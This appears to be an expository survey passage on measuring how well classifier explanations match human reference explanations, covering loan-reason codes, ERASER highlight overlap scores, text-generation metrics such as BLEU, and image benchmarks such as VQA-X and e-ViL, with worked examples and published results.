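Some researchers calculate explanation accuracy over every test case, and others only over cases the classifier labelled correctly. This choice can change which classifier scores higher. In this invented example, each reason implies one label, and each classifier has labelled 100 loan applications.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, matching reason | 63 | 54 |
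| Right label, different reason | 27 | 6 |
| Wrong label | 10 | 40 |
| Explanation accuracy over all cases | 63/100 = 63% | 54/100 = 54% |
| Explanation accuracy over correctly labelled cases | 63/90 = 70% | 54/60 = 90% |

Classifier A gives more applicants a matching reason, but B looks much better when the 40 applications it labels incorrectly are left out. Those 40 may include the hardest applications to explain. Comparing the two only on applications that both label correctly would remove this advantage.

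In tic-tac-toe, both the move and the reason were right in 96.3% of all positions. Dividing this by 97.4%, the share of moves that were right, gives the accuracy of the reasons when the move was right, 98.9%. The same division does not work for the multi-task network on skin lesions, because it outputs the group and the diagnosis separately and can get the group right but the diagnosis wrong. Its two published accuracies, 44.7% and 65.4%, are compatible with its reasons being right for anywhere from 16% to 68% of correctly diagnosed images.

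### Reasons from working experts

Later projects collected explanations from people who do the job. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020) describes a fraud detection system whose list of suspicious patterns, such as "malformed addresses", came from fraud analysts. Some training labels came from analysts, who chose patterns as they reviewed payments, and others came from an older rule-based system. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021), also on online payment fraud, reports that such imprecise rule-based labels are still valuable for training when human labels are scarce.

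In 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* replaced visual groups with clinical features. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 14 dermatologists explained the diagnoses of 3,611 images by choosing features from a fixed list and marking where they appeared. They already knew each diagnosis and had to justify it. In a test with 116 clinicians, the system's explanations increased confidence and trust but did not improve diagnostic accuracy. But a 2025 study with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a system that gave none. These results measure how useful the explanations are to doctors. As Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment showed, explanations can become more useful without being faithful.

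A measure with a similar name may not involve predicting a reason. *EnsembleSkinNet*, from December 2025, reports an "Explainability Accuracy" of 93.6%, which is the share of images in which a heat map overlapped sufficiently with the outline of the lesion.

Experts can explain their own decisions more easily than they can explain events. Hind and colleagues point out that it is hard to say from a loan application why the borrower later defaulted. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *CLSGen* when training a model to predict deaths after hospital discharge. They used a language model to write the training explanations, with up to five attempts per case. They kept the first explanation that came with the known outcome, and dropped the case if all five attempts failed. In their example, a patient leaves hospital in a stable condition and dies in a car crash on the way home. The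 discharge notes could not explain the death, so forcing the language model to give a reason would only add noise.

### When the label and reason have separate outputs

Explanation accuracy would not measure faithfulness even if the experts' reference reasons were perfect. Suppose the bank trains a multi-task network with shared layers h, a label output f and an explanation output g. For an application x, the network outputs the label f(h(x)) and the reason g(h(x)). Explanation accuracy over all cases compares g(h(x)) with the loan officers' reasons, so the calculation does not use f. The bank could replace f with a rule based on postcodes, or with a random choice, and the score would stay the same.

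Counting only correctly labelled cases does not solve the problem, because it uses f only to select which cases to count. If f were a coin flip, it would select them at random, and the expected explanation accuracy would be the same. The shared layers do not guarantee a connection either, as Wiegreffe and colleagues argued about joint training.

Experiments have come close to the coin-flip case. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained five language models to imitate decision trees. The models gave their answers and explanations in response to separate requests, so neither could influence the other. Each explanation listed conditions and ended with a verdict, and the researchers counted it as accurate if the verdict was right. On a randomly generated tree with seven levels, the explanations were at least 97.5% accurate,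 while the answers were right only 45% to 52% of the time. So although the explanations described the tree well, they could not have described how the models reached their answers.

The gap was smaller for a tree representing a fictional mortgage review. The explanations were 93.5% to 99% accurate, the answers were 81% to 86.5% accurate, and the two agreed in 82% to 87.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, a model could refuse a mortgage and separately explain why it should be issued. When Cahlik and colleagues had the models first write a short reasoning sequence and use it for both outputs, the answers and explanations always agreed. When they reversed decisions within the sequences written by one model, almost all the changes carried over to both its answers and its explanations, which is stronger evidence than agreement alone that both outputs depended on the sequence.

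Yoon and colleagues studied a model that produces both a classification probability and a text containing an explanation followed by a label. They measured agreement between the two outputs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 for predicting death within 30 days and 0.87 for checking clinical claims. Part of the disagreement on deaths may come from where the researchers set the cut-off for turning probabilities into labels. The written explanations and written labels were much more consistent with each other, with mismatches in only 0.03% of the death predictions and 4.8% of the claims. This shows only that the explanations fit the label written after them, though Yoon and colleagues take it as strong evidence that they fit the actual classification.

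Merging labels and reasons into single classes prevents contradictions between them, because the classifier can only choose pairs that appeared in training. But it could still reject an applicant because of the postcode, then use the salary to decide between "reject, salary too low" and "reject, too much existing debt". The label and reason would agree, and the reason would match the loan officer's, but the explanation would leave out the postcode. Predicting the label only from the explanation limits this problem. Another approach is to train on reasons measured from the model itself.

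TED's developers say they aim to replicate a person's reasoning, not to probe the model's, so they do not claim to have solved this problem. Hind and colleagues count it as an advantage that a company can give explanations without revealing how its algorithm works. They also suggest that asking for reasons could expose bias in the training data, since biased decisions are harder to justify. However, an officer who rejects people because of their postcodes can still write "salary too low", and TED would train the classifier to reproduce both the decisions and the false reason.

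*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), IBM's guide to its explanation software, reflects this limitation. It recommends TED for a loan officer who wants explanations in the terms that earlier officers used. For a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, it instead recommends a method that analyses the trained model.

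## Text tasks: comparison with human highlights and explanations

A highlight can partly match its reference, unlike a reason code, which either matches or doesn't. If an annotator marks "extraordinarily horrendous" in a film review and the classifier marks only "horrendous", the classifier has found some of the evidence. Written explanations are harder to compare, because two sentences can give the same reason in completely different words.

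The usual scores for highlights come from the benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which put seven datasets of human highlights into a common format and proposed ways to measure how well a model's highlights agree with the human ones. According to *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), hate-speech detection researchers still commonly use these scores.

### Scoring a partial match

Suppose an annotator marks four words of a loan application as the reason to reject it, and the classifier marks six, including three of the annotator's four.

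- Precision is the share of the classifier's words that the annotator also marked: 3/6 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the classifier found: 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.75/1.25 = 0.60.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared words by all the words that either of them marked: 3/7, or about 0.43.

In ERASER, a predicted phrase counts as a match if its IoU with any reference phrase is above 0.5. ERASER then calculates an F1 score, called overlap F1 below, from these matches. If the six words form one phrase and the four words another, the classifier gets a word F1 of 0.60 but no match.

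DeYoung and colleagues chose this rule because exact matching seemed too harsh. One extra word would spoil an exact match, usually without changing the meaning. The threshold is still fairly strict. When one phrase is compared with one reference, word F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so a match requires a word F1 above 0.67. All matches count equally, whether adequate or perfect.

Some models score every word instead of selecting a few. The highlight then depends on the cut-off score, and can range from a few words to the whole text. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. Suppose an annotator marked four words in a ten-word text, and the model ranks those four first, second, fourth and seventh. Precision at those ranks is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7. The average, a common estimate of the area, is 0.83.

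A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that the annotator marked, which is 0.4 in this example, so the chance level differs between datasets. When DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention weight, the AUPRC was 0.61 on commonsense questions, where random rankings scored 0.59, and 0.53 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, where random rankings scored only 0.07. The weights were therefore almost useless for finding the marked words in the commonsense dataset but very informative in the Wikipedia one.

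### Results on the seven datasets

The table gives results for a pipeline made of two copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. The first copy selects the evidence, and the second predicts the label from that selection alone. The last column shows how well human annotators agreed with a reference on the same kind of text.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Pipeline, overlap F1 | Pipeline, word F1 | Annotators, word F1 |
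|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide from a trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 0.46 | 0.47 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label reviews positive or negative | 774 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
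| MultiRC | Judge answers to questions that need several sentences | 303 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Answer multiple-choice commonsense questions | 28 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

These results date from 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they still show how much a score depends on the dataset. The same design matched the annotators closely on FEVER but hardly at all on BoolQ, where the evidence is somewhere in an article of several thousand words.

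On film reviews, part of the problem was that the pipeline could select only whole sentences, while annotators had marked phrases. If it selects a 20-word sentence that contains a 5-word highlight, its IoU is only 5/20 = 0.25 and its word F1 is 0.40, even though the selection includes the entire highlight.

Another model, which follows a 2016 design by Tao Lei and colleagues, could select individual words. It scored 0.91 for labelling film reviews but only 0.12 for overlap with the human highlights. A version trained on labels alone scored 0.92 for its labels and 0.01 for overlap. Yet its word F1 was higher, at 0.32 compared with 0.29, so the two agreement scores rank the models' highlights in opposite order. The labels-only version probably picked out scattered words that annotators had also marked, but rarely a whole phrase.

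In both versions, the label depends only on the selected words. Those words must have been enough to identify the verdict of most reviews, even though people would not have chosen most of them.

### How closely people agree with each other

Agreement between annotators is a natural standard for judging a model, since no model can match all of them when they disagree. In ERASER, word-level F1 between annotators ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.87 on FEVER. DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better on every dataset where they measured it.

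However, these figures are only a rough upper limit. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of three annotators with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote and so raises the score. For film reviews, two annotators had an average recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.69 against the combined reference. This would be expected if the reference included only words that both had marked, because each annotator would then have marked every word in it. The two students in Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko's study of film reviews agreed much less when compared directly with each other. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

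How researchers combine highlights from several annotators also affects a model's score. A majority vote keeps only the words most annotators marked, while a union keeps every word that anyone marked, which makes a model's highlights more likely to match the reference. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) used the union for HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts with highlights from three people each. Attention weights reached a word F1 of 0.60 and an average IoU of 0.38. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), LIME scored 0.29 on the same dataset and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.28. Some of this gap may come from differences in the references and cut-offs rather than the methods.

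*Disagreeing Rationales* questions whether there should be a single reference. It argues that for subjective tasks such as hate speech detection, a classifier should model annotators' disagreement and produce explanations that reflect it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to comparing a model with one human explanation when others are equally valid, and recommend asking domain experts to check that the scores suit the task. Both proposals would make scoring fairer to unusual but reasonable highlights. They would also make it easier for a model to match at least one reference, so researchers would need a new chance level for each dataset.

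### Enough evidence or all of it

A sufficient highlight contains enough evidence to justify the label, while an exhaustive one contains all the evidence for it. Researchers usually ask annotators for short, sufficient highlights. A model that marks everything relevant can then score poorly against them because it includes evidence the annotators left out.

Suppose a reviewer calls a film "dull" at the start and "a waste of time" at the end, and an annotator stops after marking "dull". A classifier that marks both phrases has perfect recall, but only one of its five words is in the reference, so its precision is 0.20 and its word F1 is 0.33. A classifier that marks only "a waste of time" scores zero, even though either phrase supports the label "negative".

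DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for a set of film reviews and for parts of BoolQ and Evidence Inference. They regarded the highlights in FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI as already more or less exhaustive. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree about e-SNLI, because its annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs and needed to mark only one piece of evidence for neutral or contradictory pairs. Other researchers also doubt that the FEVER highlights are exhaustive. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that nobody can reliably tell from a general description of a dataset whether its highlights are exhaustive, and they ask dataset creators to publish the exact instructions they gave annotators.

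Some labels have no sufficient highlight. In a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, a comment is labeled "no attack" because it contains nothing offensive, so annotators have nothing to highlight. Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have the same problem. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The highlight is "man" and "running on the sidewalk", but those words show that the label is "neutral" only if the reader knows that the premise doesn't mention running. Scoring a classifier against such highlights tests whether it has learned the annotators' conventions.

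Some highlights were originally collected for a purpose other than explanation. The MultiRC highlights, for example, come from a check that each question required several sentences to answer. DeYoung and colleagues later reused them as explanations.

### Asking language models to quote their evidence

Researchers can also ask a language model for a label and then for the words that mattered most. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) systematically compares such self-explanations with human highlights. The paper's latest version, from 2026, covers Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral models. The table gives agreement as kappa, where 0 is chance level.

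| Task | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.4 to 0.6 on most of the data |
| Signs of forced labour | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Claims about the climate | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.36 on the climate claims, so the low scores there partly reflect human disagreement. The self-explanations matched the human annotations more closely than post-hoc attribution methods did, which calculate how much each word contributed to the output.

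Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. They found that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement but do not fully follow the model's decision process. They think the evidence a model quotes is a guess at an explanation, based on what the model learned in training.

The reasoning behind this view is clearer in an earlier paper by the same team, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024). The team tested two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, on two tasks. One was to name the type of hazard, such as "biological" or "allergens", in each of 200 food recall titles. The other was to judge the sentiment of 200 short extracts from film reviews. Experts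 had marked one or two important words in each recall title, while the evidence in the film extracts was more spread out.

For food recalls, the models' highlights correlated clearly with the experts' highlights. So did the results of one attribution method, which multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. For film reviews, the models' highlights sometimes matched the human ones exactly and sometimes had no overlap with them. For these reviews, none of the three attribution methods produced results that correlated with the human highlights or the self-explanations.

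Randl and colleagues infer that any link between self-explanations and attribution methods is indirect. When a word like "salmonella" determines the right answer, both tend to point to it, and when no single word does, the correlation disappears. This explanation is reasonable, but the missing correlation doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and the attribution methods may also have misdescribed the models. Randl and colleagues note that these methods often give high importance to punctuation, which a model may need to read a sentence but which a person would never give as a reason for a verdict.

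Two details affect how impressive the agreement is. The prompt asked for the same number of phrases as the human reference contained, which gave the models information they would not normally have. The models were also poor at the food task, with label F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.36 averaged over the six hazard types, yet their highlights still correlated with the experts'. A model can apparently locate a hazard's name, and so agree with the expert's highlight, even when it assigns the hazard to the wrong category.

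A model can also indicate its evidence by editing the text until its own label changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to do this with as few edits as possible, and measured the share of edits that fell inside ERASER's human highlights. On film reviews, this share rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama model to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. On e-SNLI, it rose to about 0.50 in both families, from 0.26 and 0.34.

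Random word rankings had an AUPRC of 0.26 on ERASER's film reviews, which suggests that annotators marked about a quarter of the words. If so, the smallest models' edits matched the annotators' marks only slightly better than random edits would, and the largest models' edits matched them about twice as well as random edits would.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to first list the words behind its label and then change only those. This prompt produced the best agreement with human highlights in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, agreement rose from 0.54 with the plain prompt to 0.60, but the share of edits that changed the model's label fell from 94% to 83%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes explanations look more human but also makes them less faithful.

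The second half of that conclusion is too general. The listing prompt changed more labels than the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations. It did worse mainly compared with a third prompt, which kept the model's original answer in the conversation. The safer conclusion is that a prompt can improve agreement with people without reliably improving the edits.

Training on human highlights can also raise agreement with people. *Learning to Explain* describes ExpNet, a network that takes another model's attention patterns as input and learns from human highlights which words to mark. On three datasets, it matched human highlights better than all thirteen methods it was compared with, even though it was trained on highlights from other datasets. The paper attributes this to the training on human highlights. LIME and SHAP had no such training, so their lower scores, such as 0.35 and 0.33 on film-review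 sentences, are not evidence that they describe the model less accurately. Similarly, DeYoung and colleagues compared methods without such training and found that attention weights matched human highlights better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME generally did better on tests that delete the highlighted words.

### Comparing sentences by their words

Researchers borrowed most scores for written explanations from translation, summarisation and image captioning, where programs also compare a generated sentence with a human-written one. Suppose a loan officer writes this reference explanation for a rejection: "The applicant's salary is too low for the loan." One classifier outputs a correct paraphrase, "They do not earn enough to borrow this much." Another outputs "The applicant's deposit is too low for the loan", although the deposit is adequate.

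BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures precision. For each length from one to four words, it finds the share of word sequences in the new sentence that also occur in the reference. For the falsehood, these shares are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives 0.66. BLEU also penalises sentences shorter than the reference, but the falsehood and the reference both have nine words. The paraphrase shares no words with the reference and scores zero.

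ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, emphasises recall. In its simplest version, it is the share of the reference's words that appear in the new sentence. METEOR also counts different forms of a word and dictionary synonyms as matches, but lowers the score if the matching words are in a different order. It would match "pay" with "salary", but not "do not earn enough" with "salary is too low".

CIDEr and SPICE come from image captioning. CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the references. "Applicant" and "loan" would appear in almost every explanation of a rejection, so they would get less weight than "salary", and the false explanation would lose more points than it does under BLEU. SPICE breaks each sentence into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and calculates an F1 score over these. It would penalise attaching "low" to the deposit instead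 of the salary, but would still give credit for mentioning the applicant and the loan.

Embedding similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the two sentences, which don't need to share words. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the paraphrase scores much better. The falsehood also scores well because it is about almost the same thing. BARTScore, a related measure, uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given the other.

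| Method | Correct paraphrase | Fluent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE (single words) | 0 | 0.89 |
| METEOR | 0 | 0.88 |
| CIDEr | 0 | Some credit |
| SPICE | Little or no credit | Some credit |
| Embedding similarity | Fairly high | High |
| Careful grader who sees the application | Accepts | Rejects |
| Grader who sees only the explanation | Accepts | Probably accepts |

The problem also occurs in published studies. Randl and colleagues used some of these scores to compare film-review extracts with edited versions that had reversed the model's verdict. For Llama 3, the edited versions had an average single-word BLEU of 0.83 and a ROUGE of 0.81. In the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, the largest Qwen model's edits reversed its verdict on 94% of film reviews, yet the average embedding similarity between the original and edited reviews was 0.97. Length explains some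 of this, since changing a few words in a long review lowers the similarity only a little. On the much shorter e-SNLI texts, the same model's edits changed the label about as often, but the similarity was 0.72.

Several references per example make these scores fairer. If a second loan officer had written "They don't earn enough", the paraphrase would have matched part of it. Extra references don't correct the false explanation's score, because it still resembles the first reference.

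### What e-SNLI's explanations can measure

The e-SNLI dataset allows a direct test of BLEU because its test set has three human explanations for every pair of sentences. Camburu and colleagues scored the third explanation against the first two and got 22.51 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their model that predicted the label first scored 22.40 against the same two references, so its BLEU score was about the same as the human one. But when the researchers read the model's explanations, they found only about a third correct.

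Camburu and colleagues' two explain-first models had BLEU scores of 24.14 and 27.58, higher than the human annotators, even though the better model's explanations were correct only about 64% of the time, compared with roughly 90% for the humans. BLEU did rank the three models in the same order as hand grading, so it had some use for comparing similar models. Camburu and colleagues still judged it unreliable for this task and relied on their own grading.

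The researchers read the first 100 test examples. An explanation that gave k of the n arguments it needed received k/n of a point, and an uninformative template counted as wrong. For the predict-first model, they graded only the 80 examples with a correct label. The published score of 34.68% is therefore equivalent to about 28 correct explanations, or 28% of all 100 examples if explanations of wrong labels count as failures, as the researchers assume. With so few cases, the published score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The models were small networks from 2018, so the percentages are not estimates for modern language models.

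The human explanations were not all correct either. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 and reported an error rate of 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradiction. Entailment was harder because annotators had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not already in the premise, while one reason was enough for the other labels. The overall rate is hard to reconcile with the separate ones, because the three labels are about equally common in the dataset and a balanced sample would have given an error rate of about 12%.

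Another fault was repetitive wording. Some workers copied both sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues detected these templates automatically and had workers rewrite 11% of the explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the remaining explanations still largely follow 28 label-specific patterns, but they don't think this is necessarily bad. "X is another form of Y" may be the natural way to explain an entailment, and it is informative if X and Y are right.

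However, common sentence patterns make word-overlap scores less informative. If the reference is "A man is not a woman" and the model writes "A dog is not a cat", four of its six words match. A model can get these matches by learning the usual sentence pattern for a contradiction, without identifying the contradiction.

The patterns also make labels easy to infer from the explanations. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the human explanation, not the two sentences it was about, and it predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, since a good explanation should point to the right label. But wording alone can also reveal the label, because "does not imply" suggests a neutral pair whatever follows. Some later scores try to correct for this label leakage. A good explanation does not have to reveal its label. "A woman is a person"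 can explain why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "there is no person in the park".

Other datasets have worse problems. CoS-E, which has written explanations as well as highlights, had fewer checks on its annotators. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the irrelevant sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] was given as the explanation for 529 different questions, probably by one person. A classifier that explained its answer to one of those questions sensibly would score poorly because its explanation wouldn't match that sentence. They also note that some researchers consider the dataset unusable.

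Annotators may disagree with the label they are explaining. The e-SNLI workers received labels that other people had chosen, and people often disagree on natural language inference labels. An explanation written by someone who doubts the label may be a guess. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least asking whether the annotator accepts the label. They also suggest having a second group edit the explanations, which improves quality and adds variety.

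### Grading by people and by language models

Human graders can recognise a paraphrase, and they can reject a falsehood if they check it against the input. However, they are expensive, and Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrik's Cube* that evaluators of generated text usually have no specific training and choose their own criteria. The paper introduces a rubric, like the ones teachers use for essays, that breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions.

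The grader first checks that the explanation states a decision and gives a reason for it. If it does, the grader considers its grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. An explanation that fails on any of these is a bad "commentary", and grading stops. If it passes, the grader looks for evidence and decides whether it is plausible. For explanations that try to persuade the reader, the grader also checks whether their stance is clear.

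Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected about 26,000 explanations from people and six language models, for tasks ranging from commonsense reasoning to essay scoring. They found that poor explanations from language models mostly failed because they weren't concise, and rarely because of word choice or cohesion. This result depends on the rubric's order, because graders fail a wordy explanation, even a true one, before they reach the question about evidence. They also never reach that question for a short explanation that offers no evidence, so a false one could pass as a good commentary unless the grader notices the mistake under another heading.

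The rubric also leaves out faithfulness, which Galvan-Sosa and colleagues call fidelity, because they wanted criteria that apply to any explanation, including a person's.

Language models are a cheaper alternative to human graders. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested them on highlights from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A legal expert judged whether the highlighted passages were sufficient and supported the predicted outcome, and several language models answered the same questions. At best, the models reached fair agreement with the expert, conventionally defined as a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. Results generally improved with more examples, and one model, Gemma, did very poorly on sufficiency when given only one.

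The test covered only 30 documents, and the paper warns that its agreement figures are not statistically reliable. The expert's judgements were stable across different highlights, but the language models often disagreed about the same document. On a task like this, switching graders could change a classifier's score even if its explanations stayed the same.

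## Image tasks: comparison with human-marked regions and justifications

For image classifiers, the reference explanation is usually a written justification or a mask, which is a region that an annotator has outlined as the evidence. The classifier may draw a box around its own evidence or produce a heat map that weights every part of the image.

### Scoring a marked region

Intersection over union can also compare regions, by counting pixels instead of words. A heat map first needs a cut-off, such as keeping every pixel with at least half the highest weight. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which avoids the cut-off by checking only whether the map's highest point lies inside the mask. The score is the share of images with a hit. Some versions are more lenient. *There and Back Again* (2020), for example, accepts a point within 15 pixels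 of the object.

Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn the heat map into the mask, if both are seen as piles of earth of equal size. Work is the weight moved times the distance it moves, so lower is better. Rank correlation measures how well the heat map and the human marking agree when the parts of the image are ranked by weight in each. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

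Suppose a photograph of a western grebe is divided into a 4 × 4 grid. An annotator marks the two leftmost squares of the top row, which contain the bird's head. Map A puts 40% of its weight on the first marked square and 30% on each of the two rightmost squares of the bottom row. Map B puts 30% on each marked square and 40% on the square next to them.

| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
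| Intersection over union | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Rank correlation | 0.36 | 0.72 |

A does better on the pointing game, although most of its weight is in the opposite corner, and B does better on the other three scores. B's distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, because 20% of its weight has to move one square and 20% has to move two to match the annotator, who gives each marked square 50%. If B's stray 40% were in the bottom right corner instead, the distance would rise to 2.2, but the other scores would stay the same because they don't depend on how far the stray weight is from the marked squares.

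Published results show similar conflicts. In *G-CAME* (2023), maps from a method called D-RISE peaked inside the correct object's box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the maps' weight fell inside the box.

### Justifying and pointing in VQA-X and ACT-X

In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected human-marked regions and written justifications for two tasks. One dataset, VQA-X, contains 32,886 question-answer pairs about photographs and 41,817 written explanations. The researchers chose questions that annotators thought a child under nine could not answer, to avoid questions like "What is the color of the banana?", whose answers are hard to justify. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers.

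ACT-X has 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, with three explanations for each photograph. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..." in at least ten words, without naming the activity. For a sample of images from each dataset, three people also outlined the regions that best justified the answer. As in e-SNLI, the annotators received the right answer in advance.

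The researchers' model, PJ-X, computes an attention map over a 14 × 14 grid and uses it to choose an answer. It then combines the image, question and answer to compute a second attention map, its "pointing", and writes a sentence to explain the answer based on the parts of the image that this map emphasises. The researchers trained PJ-X on answers and sentences but not on outlined regions, so it had to learn where to point from the sentences.

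The table compares the full model with two simpler versions. The "people" columns give the share of sentences, from 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly, that at least two of three judges considered as good as or better than a human explanation.

| Version | VQA-X, BLEU | VQA-X, people | ACT-X, BLEU | ACT-X, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on image descriptions | 6.1 | 34.5% | 6.9 | 22.9% |
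| Trained on explanations, without pointing | 18.0 | 40.1% | 16.9 | 21.4% |
| Full model | 19.8 | 45.1% | 24.5 | 38.2% |

On VQA-X, the full model scored 18.6 for METEOR, 44.0 for ROUGE, 73.4 for CIDEr and 15.4 for SPICE. On ACT-X, it scored 21.5, 46.9, 58.7 and 16.0. BLEU was again an unreliable guide to quality. On ACT-X, training on explanations instead of descriptions more than doubled the BLEU score without improving people's ratings.

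To get these scores, Park and colleagues gave the explaining part of the model the correct answer instead of the model's own. Where PJ-X had answered wrongly, the automatic scores are therefore for a justification of an answer it did not give. When they used the model's own answers, BLEU barely changed on VQA-X (19.5) but fell to 15.3 on ACT-X.

The pointing results compare each map with the regions people outlined.

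| Map | VQA-X, distance | VQA-X, correlation | ACT-X, distance | ACT-X, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random point | 6.71 | 0.00 | 6.59 | 0.00 |
| Equal weight everywhere | 3.60 | 0.00 | 3.25 | 0.00 |
| Attention for answering | 2.77 | 0.22 | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Attention for explaining | 2.64 | 0.34 | 2.54 | 0.39 |

Park and colleagues' model computes the explaining map after it has chosen the answer, so this map cannot have influenced the choice. The answering map did influence the choice, but it matched people's outlines less closely, and on ACT-X it was further from them than a map with equal weight everywhere. Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations improves pointing. Attention is only rough evidence of what a model used, but judging the maps by human agreement here favors the one with the weaker connection to the prediction.

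An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), acknowledges that the generated text may not reflect the decision process. It suggests checking whether the model's attention maps for the decision and the explanation highlight the same regions.

### Judging whether the model was right

In a further test, people saw an image, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer. They judged whether the model had answered correctly. The model was correct in half the cases.

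| Explanation shown | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| From the version trained on descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| From the version without pointing | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and region from the full model | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The explanations clearly helped people detect mistakes, but they may have done so by revealing the predicted answer, a problem called label leakage. In one example, PJ-X wrongly predicts "vacuuming", points to an object that looks like a vacuum cleaner and writes a justification for vacuuming. Anyone who knows the correct activity can tell from this explanation that the prediction is wrong. A sentence that only repeated the predicted answer would work even better, although it would give no reason for the prediction.

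None of these results measures faithfulness. The text and pointing scores measure agreement with people who were justifying the right answer, and an explanation can score well on the judging test by revealing the predicted answer.

### Combining answers and explanations in e-ViL

Before 2021, researchers evaluated such models in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. *e-ViL* (2021) introduced a common benchmark with three datasets. They are VQA-X, VCR, which has questions about film scenes that require common sense, and e-SNLI-VE, which replaces the premises in e-SNLI with photographs. The overall score is

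S_O = S_T × S_E

where S_T is the score for the answers, usually accuracy, and S_E is the average explanation score over correctly answered examples. Human raters first answer the question themselves, then say whether the explanation justifies the answer. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0.

On VQA-X, the model RVT scored higher than PJ-X for its explanations (67.1 against 65.4) but lower for its answers (68.6 against 76.4), so its overall score was lower (46.0 against 49.9). The benchmark's own model, e-UG, scored 71.5 for explanations, 80.5 for answers and 57.6 overall. Human explanations scored 84.5.

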